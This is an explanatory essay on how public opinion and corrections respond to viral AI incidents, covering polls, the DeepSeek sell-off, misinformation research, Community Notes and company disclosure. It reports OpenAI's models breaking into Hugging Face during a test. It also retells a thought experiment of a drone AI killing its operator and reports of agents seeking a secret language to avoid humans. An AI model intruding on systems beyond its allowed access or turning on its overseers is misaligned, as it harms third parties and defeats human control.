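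| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change | Change among people asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| There is too little government regulation of AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Opposes new data centres in the area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

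Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which are narrower in the last column because the same people answered both times. General views of AI barely changed, while opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points. That rise shows the survey could detect a large shift, which makes the stability of the other answers more convincing.

However, a total can stay stable while many individual answers change. People's two answers about AI's national impact had a correlation of only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Some people had become more worried and others less, or had answered a little carelessly, and the differences cancelled out.

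Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) contrasts an abstract subject with a concrete one, local data centres. Protesters were rallying against data centres in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones. People could picture a data centre near their home, and they heard about data centres for months. A viral post concerns something distant and usually drops out of the news within days. But the survey offers little evidence about the year's biggest incidents, because its second wave ended two days before OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face and seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

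#### Liberals and conservatives

National totals can also hide different trends among groups. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

Coxon's post probably had nothing to do with this. When the article appeared on YouGov's website, the site was still featuring an August 28–31 poll as that week's poll, which suggests that the interviews took place before September 8. Even if some took place later, the comparison covers three years in which liberals heard about hundreds of AI stories, so it can't show the effect of any one of them.

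### September and October 2026

For Coxon's post, the best evidence comes from pollsters who had asked the same question earlier in the year. They don't agree.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 39% called AI's impact on society negative, up from 36% in August. This is the highest figure since the question began in March, as Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports. But the poll has a margin of error of three points. If August's was the same, the margin on the change is about four points, so there may have been no rise. A record high is also weaker evidence of a rise when the series is short. If Reuters/Ipsos asked the question every month and opinion never moved, the seventh reading would still be the highest about one time in seven.

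Quinnipiac University's polling found no rise in the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives after Coxon's post, the Hugging Face intrusion and the Navier–Stokes proof. That share had already risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the same period, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. The late September edition, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the share expecting more harm than good at 53%.

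Quinnipiac's question is not ideal for measuring the effect of Coxon's warning, because a person can become much more worried about extinction without changing their mind about whether AI helps with daily life. YouGov did find growing concern in its survey of September 18–21, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. The increase could be a reaction to the post or part of a trend that had started earlier.

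Together, these polls suggest the post changed general attitudes by a few points at most. They don't rule out a larger effect on fear of extinction, and they can't show how long any effect lasted because none of them includes later answers to the same question.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed stories about AI companies calling for slower development. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, notes that Coxon had a Wikipedia article the day after the post. The poll also found that 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be bad. This evidence shows attention and policy preferences, but it does not show that people had changed their minds.

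### Why polls give such different totals

Between about a quarter and about three-quarters of Americans feared in 2026 that AI could end humanity, depending on the poll. Politico's September poll is near the top of that range, at 63% according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), probably describing the same poll, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

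| Poll in 2026 | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May 29–June 3 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% called it likely |
| YouGov, March 31–April 2 | Whether AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% concerned |
| The Express Tribune, September | Whether AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

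Most of the difference between these results probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from fear nearly tripling over the summer. People judge a probability when asked whether extinction is likely, but describe a feeling when asked whether they are concerned. They can reasonably be concerned about something they consider unlikely, as parents worry about house fires without expecting one. In a group of 100 people, 27 might think extinction is likely, 46 might think it unlikely but worry about it, and 27 might not worry. A pollster who asked them whether extinction was likely would report 27%, and one who asked whether they were concerned would report 73%.

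The event described also matters. Saying that future AI "could potentially threaten" survival is a much weaker claim than saying that AI "will cause the end" of the human race, because someone can agree with the first and still expect people to deal with the threat.

The answer options explain another part of the gap. YouGov's online survey let people choose "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% gave no opinion in Quinnipiac's poll. If YouGov's undecided people had split the same way as everyone else, its 45% would have been 54%, which would close about a third of the 28-point gap with Quinnipiac.

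Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. YouGov's 2026 survey asked about extinction at the end of a long list that had already covered deepfakes, lost jobs, weapons and the use of deadly force, which might have made respondents more likely to worry about extinction. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of YouGov's 2023 result, one commenter argued that the wording of the concern question probably biased the answers. If the bias is the same each time, it affects the measured level of concern but not the trend, so for tracking opinion over time, keeping the wording the same matters more than perfecting it.

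Naming AI in a poll question may matter less than it seems. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, 41% were concerned. Respondents may have thought of AI anyway, or their answers may reflect a general unease about technology that has little to do with AI news.

People also seem more wary of AI than terrified of it. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, which let people choose several words to describe their feelings about AI, 54% chose "cautious", the most common answer, and only 23% chose "scared". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing it themselves.

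#### Belief without priority

A viral incident could also make people care more about a risk they already believed in. In Jain's poll, most voters who called extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues, so AI could become a much higher priority without anyone's beliefs changing. Jain argued that people treat AI's dangers as theoretical until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compared this to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it.

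The same poll offers a little support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most exposure to AI. But voters may simply value those jobs more. To test whether Coxon's post changed priorities, a pollster would have to ask voters again for their top two issues, using the same list and wording.

### A message test before and after Hugging Face

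The research firm Engagious tested whether a real incident persuades people better than warnings do. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each part.

In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Catastrophic risks had sounded like conjecture in July, but the August participants took them seriously, and many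 were horrified.

This suggests that an event can persuade people who distrust the person giving the warning. A conservative who suspects Altman of seeking attention can still accept that OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

The evidence is weaker than the firm's description suggests. Engagious gives no dial scores and doesn't state how many people took part. Between the rounds, it also replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and openly acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made the second script more persuasive. A better test would have been to assign people at random, on the same day, to hear either the leaders' warnings or the Hugging Face story, and contact them again a month later.

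Engagious does not name a sponsor. Its report recommends the most effective story "in support of safety guardrails", so whoever commissioned the work probably wanted arguments for regulation. Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side and found its arguments weak, but does not explain who wrote the script or how hard they tried.

Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face intrusion, even though OpenAI's disclosure had dominated technology news three to four weeks earlier. This helps to explain why national polls move so little. In the groups, participants heard the story from a script they had agreed to sit through, while most people who come across such a story online can scroll past it.

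### How politicians' cues can fix a reaction

When a subject is new, many people have no settled opinion on it and look to politicians they trust. The political scientist John Zaller described this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). If leaders of both parties agree, people who follow politics closely tend to move in the same direction. If the leaders split, these people move apart, because they hear their own side's message most clearly and accept it most readily. In a series of experiments, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) found that people judged a welfare policy largely by which party they were told supported it, while believing they were judging it on its merits.

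The first reactions to Coxon did not follow party lines. According to Gilmour (2026) in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills*, liberal and conservative commentators, politicians and investors had all commented by September 9. Five days later, President Donald Trump called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax in a series of Truth Social posts. Stan (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump compared those fears to the Russia investigation and both impeachments. Vice-President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

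Trump's comparison with impeachment gives his supporters a reason to reject the warning without examining it, because it groups AI risk with accusations they already consider false and hostile. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, which encourages people to look for a hidden motive. Once a subject has become a test of loyalty, people who change their minds risk disapproval from their own side, and later evidence has less effect.

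A poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16 suggests that this had not yet happened. According to *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary that names no pollster, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. When asked to choose, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation. But one or two days is little time for a cue to spread. The safety question also doesn't measure belief in the hoax claim, because someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy may still want AI to be safe.

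By September 18–21 the parties looked further apart. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Most of the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans existed before Trump's posts. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll had found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. The two polls asked different questions, so the three-point difference means little.

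Republicans had not broadly accepted the hoax claim by October either. AP-NORC's "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (October 2026) found that 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Bangor Daily News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) also emphasised that the worries crossed party lines. But a Republican can want slower development because of jobs, children or electricity bills and still agree with Trump about extinction.

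Party cues don't always outweigh arguments. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) showed Americans persuasive messages on a range of policies, sometimes telling them that their own party's leader held the opposite view. The leader's position shifted people's opinions, but the messages were about as persuasive with it as without it. If opinion about AI works the same way, Republicans who hear about the next incident will still respond to the facts, though from a more sceptical starting point. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people the same question before and after a leader takes a position, and checking whether the partisan gap grows most among those who follow politics closely.

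### DeepSeek and the stock market

Share prices respond within minutes, while polls take days. Prices also reflect decisions that cost money rather than what people are willing to tell an interviewer. In January 2025, share prices reflected a sudden change of belief about AI.

On January 20, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to the best American ones. In December the company had reported that the final training run for the earlier model it built R1 on cost only about $5.6 million. Investors began to wonder whether AI companies would need so many chips to train their models, and Nvidia sells most of those chips. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered.

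The rest of the market is a rough comparison group. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell about 3% that day, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose. Investors were therefore reacting to something about AI and chips rather than to bad news for the whole economy.

The timing of the sell-off is harder to explain as a simple response to evidence. DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week, and Nvidia's shares had risen during that week. The change over the weekend was mostly in attention, as DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart. Investors may have needed time to understand the technical reports, or they may have sold because they saw others worrying. Both explanations predict a delay followed by a rush, so the timing does not distinguish between them.

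Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day, recovering a little under half of the loss. By February 20 they were within about 2% of their price before the fall. They didn't close above that price until June, but a separate fall over tariffs in April makes it hard to attribute the delay to DeepSeek.

Even such a clear movement doesn't show exactly what investors believed. A 17% fall would fit if they were certain that Nvidia had lost 17% of its value, or if they saw a one-in-three chance that it had lost half. The price reflects both how likely people think a claim is and how much they think it matters. It also reflects guesses about what other investors will do, so a trader who thinks a panic is foolish may still sell early to avoid the worst of it.

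Many investors accepted that AI could be much cheaper to build but decided that people would then use far more of it, and so would need more chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument in public as the fall began. The price recovery alone therefore doesn't show whether investors stopped believing DeepSeek or only changed their minds about what cheaper AI would mean for chip demand.

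Share prices also leave out most of the public. They give more weight to people with more money, and they exist only for companies with publicly traded shares. Anthropic had none when Coxon resigned. Even if it had, a warning about human extinction would be difficult to price, because nobody could collect on a bet that it was right.

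## Whether corrections undo the first account

Some of what people read in the first hours of a viral AI incident usually turns out to be wrong, and somebody usually corrects it. One view is that the first version sticks, and people go on reasoning from it even when they know it is false. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence for this in *Misinformation and Its Correction*. A more optimistic view is that corrections work on the people who read them, but arrive late and reach fewer people than the original story.

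Both views could be right. If a correction undoes half of a false story's effect on a reader, but only one reader in five sees it, then it undoes a tenth of the effect overall.

### The warehouse fire

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert named the continued influence effect, people's tendency to keep relying on a statement in their reasoning after it has been corrected. In their study, American students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that might have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that the closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read that it had been empty. A control group read only that it was empty.

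Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group referred to the paint and gas more often when explaining the fire. According to Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, the difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. They repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and also found the effect.

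In another version, Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers (2019) gave their control group a correction that mentioned the paint and gas, although that group had never read the false report. The control group then referred to the paint and gas as often as the people who had read it. The denial itself may have given the control group the idea, or the correction may have worked completely and both groups were only guessing what burns in a warehouse. Laurent and colleagues point out that the result is consistent with either explanation.

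#### Why a bare denial is weak

One explanation for continued influence is that people remember the false statement but fail to recall the correction. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes another, which is that the correction leaves a gap in people's mental model of the event. If investigators say only that the closet was empty, readers no longer know why there were explosions. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, says that people often prefer a wrong but complete account to an incomplete one.

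Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied on the paint and gas much less if the correction also gave another cause, such as arson. A bare denial also raises the question in the title of Bush, Johnson and Seifert's *The Implications of Corrections: Then Why Did You Mention It?* Readers may suspect there was something in the closet after all.

The effect is less reliable when the false statement doesn't explain an event. In *Did he or didn't he?*, researchers told participants something bad about a person and then retracted it. One experiment found a small lasting effect on what participants thought of the person, and two found none. This fits the mental-model explanation, since people can form an impression of someone without having to explain an event.

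### How large the effects are

In the meta-analysis *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) combined the results of 65 tests of corrections and found a moderate effect on belief. The effect was much smaller for real-world misinformation than for stories made up by experimenters. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that only a small influence remained after corrections.

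But in a third meta-analysis, Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin (2023) concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, "not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result came from pooling measures of how much belief a correction removed with measures of how much belief remained, and counting the remaining belief as negative.

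Suppose a false report raises people's average belief in a claim from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 50. Pooling the ten points removed with the ten that remain gives a result of zero, even though the correction undid half the damage. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

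In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooling, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both things. They said they had never suggested corrections had no effect, and gave the effect of corrections alone as *d* = 0.39.

The measure *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Some of these studies report a correlation, *r*, instead. For groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), which puts all the results on one scale:

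| Effect | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of invented misinformation (Walter and Murphy) | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Correction of all kinds (Walter and Murphy) | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Correction of science misinformation (Chan and Albarracin) | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Correction of real-world misinformation (Walter and Murphy) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Influence left after a correction (Walter and Tukachinsky) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

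With a *d* of 0.39, about 65% of people who read a correction would believe the false claim less than the average person who didn't read it. Corrections therefore help, but they fall well short of eliminating the false belief. The small figure in the last row is encouraging, but it is an average, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people had seen it several times, or if time had passed before the correction. All three conditions are common in viral AI incidents, which often begin with an insider and spread through thousands of reposts.

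### What became of the backfire effect

When Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, none of the corrections strengthened the false belief. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported such a "backfire effect" in 2010, after some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction when they read that it hadn't. That finding became famous and seemed to be a reason to leave false beliefs alone.

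In another version of the theory, a correction could backfire by repeating a false claim and so making it more familiar. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested this on people who had never met the claim before, for whom backfire seemed most likely. The corrections did not backfire immediately or a week later. People who distrusted the correction showed a hint of backfire on one measure but not another. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, reminding readers of the false statement made the correction work better, probably because they could see what had changed.

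A correction may still fail to persuade people, but fear of making things worse is rarely a good reason to withhold one.

### When the correction arrives

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it is better to warn people before they read a false story or to correct it afterwards. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after it. A control group saw no tags. Everyone rated the headlines again a week later.

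Tags shown after the headline reduced errors by 25.3% compared with the control group, and tags shown alongside it reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline made almost no difference, with 6.6% more errors in one experiment and 5.7% fewer in the other. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag works like feedback in a lesson, where people remember the answer better if they have already made a guess.

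For false headlines alone, the difference between a tag shown after the headline and one shown alongside it could have been due to chance. The later tag's advantage came mainly from true headlines, which people believed more a week later. The later tag also appeared within seconds of the headline, while the reader was still paying attention. A correction published the next day has to reach the reader again, and the reader may not remember it for long. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes a "sleeper effect", in which people forget the warning but remember the story.

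#### Community Notes

X's Community Notes is the best-studied system for correcting posts while they spread. Volunteers propose notes that add context to a misleading post, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Corrections take time to appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined the first four years of Community Notes and found that notes appeared after an average of 26 hours. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note displayed one. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check by an institution came four days after a false story first appeared, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

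Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the effect of notes once they appear. They tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a note. For each post with a note, they estimated what would have happened without it by combining data from posts that had spread similarly but never received one. Notes cut later reposts by 46.1%, but the reduction over a post's whole life was only 11.6%, because most of the reposting had happened before the note appeared.

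| Time between post and note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts | Share of reposts made before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | about 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | about 72% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | about 89% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 98% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If halving the later reposts cuts the total by a quarter, half of the reposts came before the note. Each row covers a quarter of the notes, so even the fastest quarter came after about half of the reposts. This supports the optimistic view, since the notes work well when they arrive early, but repost counts don't measure how many people believed the claim.

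AI programs have written Community Notes on X since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the following year. In June 2026 their own AI writer produced 52% of them. They work on Community Notes for X's owner, so they are describing their own product. People still have to rate the notes, and a note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports that notes on health posts took a median of six to seven hours to appear as proposals and another six to seven to get a verdict. AI can shorten only the first delay. Laprevotte designed a quicker rule for accepting notes, but in a test on past data it saved a median of just 0.9 hours on notes that X also published.

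Ordinary replies are much quicker. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones received a reply debunking them within two hours. So the correct information is often there early, but readers have to find it among the other replies and decide which to trust.

### The chatbots that Facebook "shut down"

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech described chatbots they had trained to bargain over books, hats and balls. The training did not reward the bots for keeping to English, and they drifted into a shorthand. Kahn (2026) explains in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that a bot might say "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it wanted three items and the other bot could have the rest. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the experiment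 and carried on.

By the end of July, the story had become one about frightened engineers. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) lists headlines such as "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins". (Skynet is the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.) The excitement peaked on Monday, July 31, according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News called the incident an "artificial intelligence emergency".

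Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied on Facebook that evening. Netimperative quotes Batra's explanation that agents often find unintuitive ways to maximise their reward, and that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down AI. Otherwise, Batra wrote, every AI researcher would be "shutting down AI" whenever they stopped a program. The next day, The Register published its correction and the fact-checking site Snopes examined the story. A week later, Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) noted that Facebook had issued no statement.

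The correction to the 2017 story was quick and gave a replacement explanation, but the same plot returned in 2026, when Moltbook became famous and some reports described agents seeking a secret language to avoid humans. Batra told Kahn that the agents' models had no doubt learned from coverage of the 2017 experiment, so that "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo". If Batra is right, the misleading story influenced what AI models wrote as well as what people believed, though nobody has traced a particular post to it. Kahn retold the 2017 story accurately, so not all later coverage has repeated the mistake.

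The bots had developed a shorthand, as the original story said, so a correction that dismissed the whole story would also have been wrong. Kahn points out that other researchers have repeatedly seen AI agents invent ways of communicating when they have to cooperate.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. The drone attacked the operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack the sites. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, as DroneXL (2023) reported on June 1.

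Hamilton was a credible source who appeared to have first-hand knowledge, so people had better reason to believe him than an anonymous screenshot. But no such test had taken place. According to Aviacionline, he contacted the society's magazine to say that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The society posted an updated summary on June 2, which Business2Community reproduces. The correction came about a day after the story spread, from the person who had made the claim. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the error.

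In the statement quoted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, Hamilton said the Air Force had "never run that experiment" but called the result a "plausible outcome". He could settle whether the Air Force had run a test, but a thought experiment can't show how likely a real drone is to behave this way.

Publishers handled the correction unevenly. Willison (2023) had quoted the society's summary on June 1 and added an update to the same entry. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* acknowledged that Jalopnik had run the original story. The Daily Kos page includes the society's correction, but its headline still reports the killing. A June 2026 copy of Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* still describes a "test" in which the drone decided to remove its operator. Someone who finds that page through a search engine could think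 the test really happened.

Nobody surveyed the people who read either story, so how many still believe them is unknown.

### When the dismissal is wrong

People who remember the chatbots and the drone have some reason to doubt the next report of AI misbehaviour. That doubt can also be mistaken. Some Bluesky users wrongly dismissed the Hugging Face intrusion as marketing, and Gary Marcus was wrong to dismiss Eric Schmidt's prediction about AI and mathematics.

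Such dismissals are seldom corrected. One reason is that a false alarm usually has a victim who wants to correct it, while a company whose model did misbehave may be glad if people assume the story is hype. The false alarms made Batra's work look sinister and Hamilton's employer look reckless, so both had a motive to speak up quickly.

A correction may also come too late. People can often refute a false report within days by showing that the event never happened, but a prediction may take a year to come true. By then the post that mocked the prediction has stopped spreading, so a note under it would reach almost nobody. News outlets will report the event, but they have little reason to list the people who said it was impossible.

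Dismissals can also be too vague to refute. "It's just marketing" could mean that the event never happened, that the company exaggerated it, or only that the company benefited from the publicity. Someone who meant that the event never happened can switch to the last meaning when evidence shows that it did. And people who have decided that a story is fake are less likely to read the follow-up.

Mistaken doubt isn't especially hard to correct once someone tries. In Brashier and colleagues' experiments, "true" tags increased belief in true headlines a week later, wherever the tags appeared. Fact-checkers could make more use of this by publishing confirmations of doubtful-sounding claims as prominently as debunkings, and by recording claims that they or others dismissed too early.

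### What a correction must contain

A correction should name the statement that was wrong and explain what happened instead. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews evidence that refutations with an explanation work better than simple retractions, and that detailed ones seem to work better than short ones. The replacement should explain as much as the false account did. For the 2017 story, a good correction might read:

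> Facebook's chatbots had drifted into a shorthand because nothing in their training rewarded them for using English. Facebook did not shut them down out of fear. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training and continued the work.

This explains the odd language and the change to the experiment, the two facts that made the frightening version seem plausible. It also keeps what was true in the original story.

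The order in which a correction presents the false claim and the facts matters less. Many guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of the facts. In two experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared the sandwich with giving the false claim first and the facts afterwards. Both formats worked well, and the sandwich had no advantage. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, also found that format made little difference.

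Sometimes a correction can't offer a replacement account because nobody yet knows what happened. The writer should then say which part of the first account is false and which part is still unknown, even though the gap makes the correction less persuasive. A guess may persuade readers better that day, but if it is wrong, it will need a correction too. The claim that people wrote everything on Moltbook was a guess of this kind.

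## What AI companies can say in the first hours

When a viral AI incident involves a company's own model, the company has to decide what to tell the public before it fully understands what happened. One view is that it should speak at once and say clearly what it doesn't know. The other is that it should wait, because an early mistake makes people trust the company less, and releasing details early may help attackers or damage an investigation.

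After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI would publish a technical report once its review was complete. These positions were closer than they sounded, because OpenAI had already made a first statement and Delangue was asking for the evidence behind it. A company can publish a first statement within hours even if the evidence takes weeks to assemble.

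### What the research supports

The best-known advice to speak early comes from *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its first three principles are to be first, be right and be credible. Being first matters because people often stick with the source they heard from first. Officials can speak early and still meet the CDC's standard for being right, which includes saying what they don't yet know and how they are trying to find out.

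The CDC wrote the manual for epidemics and disasters, where people warned within the hour can boil their water or leave the building. Most people who read about a viral AI incident can't do anything about it, so a short delay does them less harm. But some people can act, as when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and advised users to check their accounts and replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. Users needed that advice before anyone knew whose AI had broken in.

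Admitting uncertainty probably harms trust less than companies often fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain it was. The statement lowered trust in the figure and its source only a little, and mostly when it was vague and verbal. A numerical range hardly lowered trust at all.

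That evidence is a good reason to write "at least two models" instead of "a number of models may have taken part". It is weaker support for a company that has to admit it doesn't know what its own model did, because readers expect an unemployment figure to have a margin of error but may take the company's admission as a sign of incompetence.

The experiments also didn't test what happens when the first account turns out to be wrong, but Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) did. They gave British adults an announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine in either certain or uncertain terms, then gave them information that conflicted with it. Trust in the government and willingness to have the vaccine fell further among those who had read the certain version. So the people who want to wait are right that early errors reduce trust, but much of the loss comes from having sounded sure.

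A company that wants to be both early and right should also make fewer claims. If each claim in a statement has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a statement with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing an error, while one with three has about a 14% chance.

#### Disclosing one's own bad news

Psychologists use "stealing thunder" to mean revealing damaging information about yourself before someone else does. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) tested it in mock trials, where jurors were kinder to a defendant whose own lawyer had brought up the damaging facts first. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that readers considered a company more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis, and that those who considered it more credible thought the crisis less severe.

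Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper (2003) found that journalists considered a spokesperson who disclosed a crisis before others did more credible, but were also more interested in the story. In another mock trial, Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams (2003) found that the tactic's advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer pointed it out to jurors. Critics do the same when they call an AI company's disclosure marketing.

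These studies measured how the crisis affected the organisation's reputation, which isn't the same as how well the public understood what happened. If an incident is severe, a disclosure that makes it seem less severe helps the company but misleads readers. The findings usefully give companies a selfish reason to speak first, but readers still have to check what companies tell them.

#### What a company can hold back

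Companies should withhold some details at first. OpenAI waited until July 28, a week after its first statement, to name the software whose flaw its models had exploited. The software's maker needed time to fix the flaw, and readers could understand the incident without the name. A company should also contact other victims before it names them.

A company has less reason to stay silent to protect an investigation when the intruder is its own model. A human attacker who learns they have been detected can destroy evidence and disappear. OpenAI could stop its test and preserve the records, and had begun doing both before it published anything.

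### The Hugging Face intrusion, as the public learned of it

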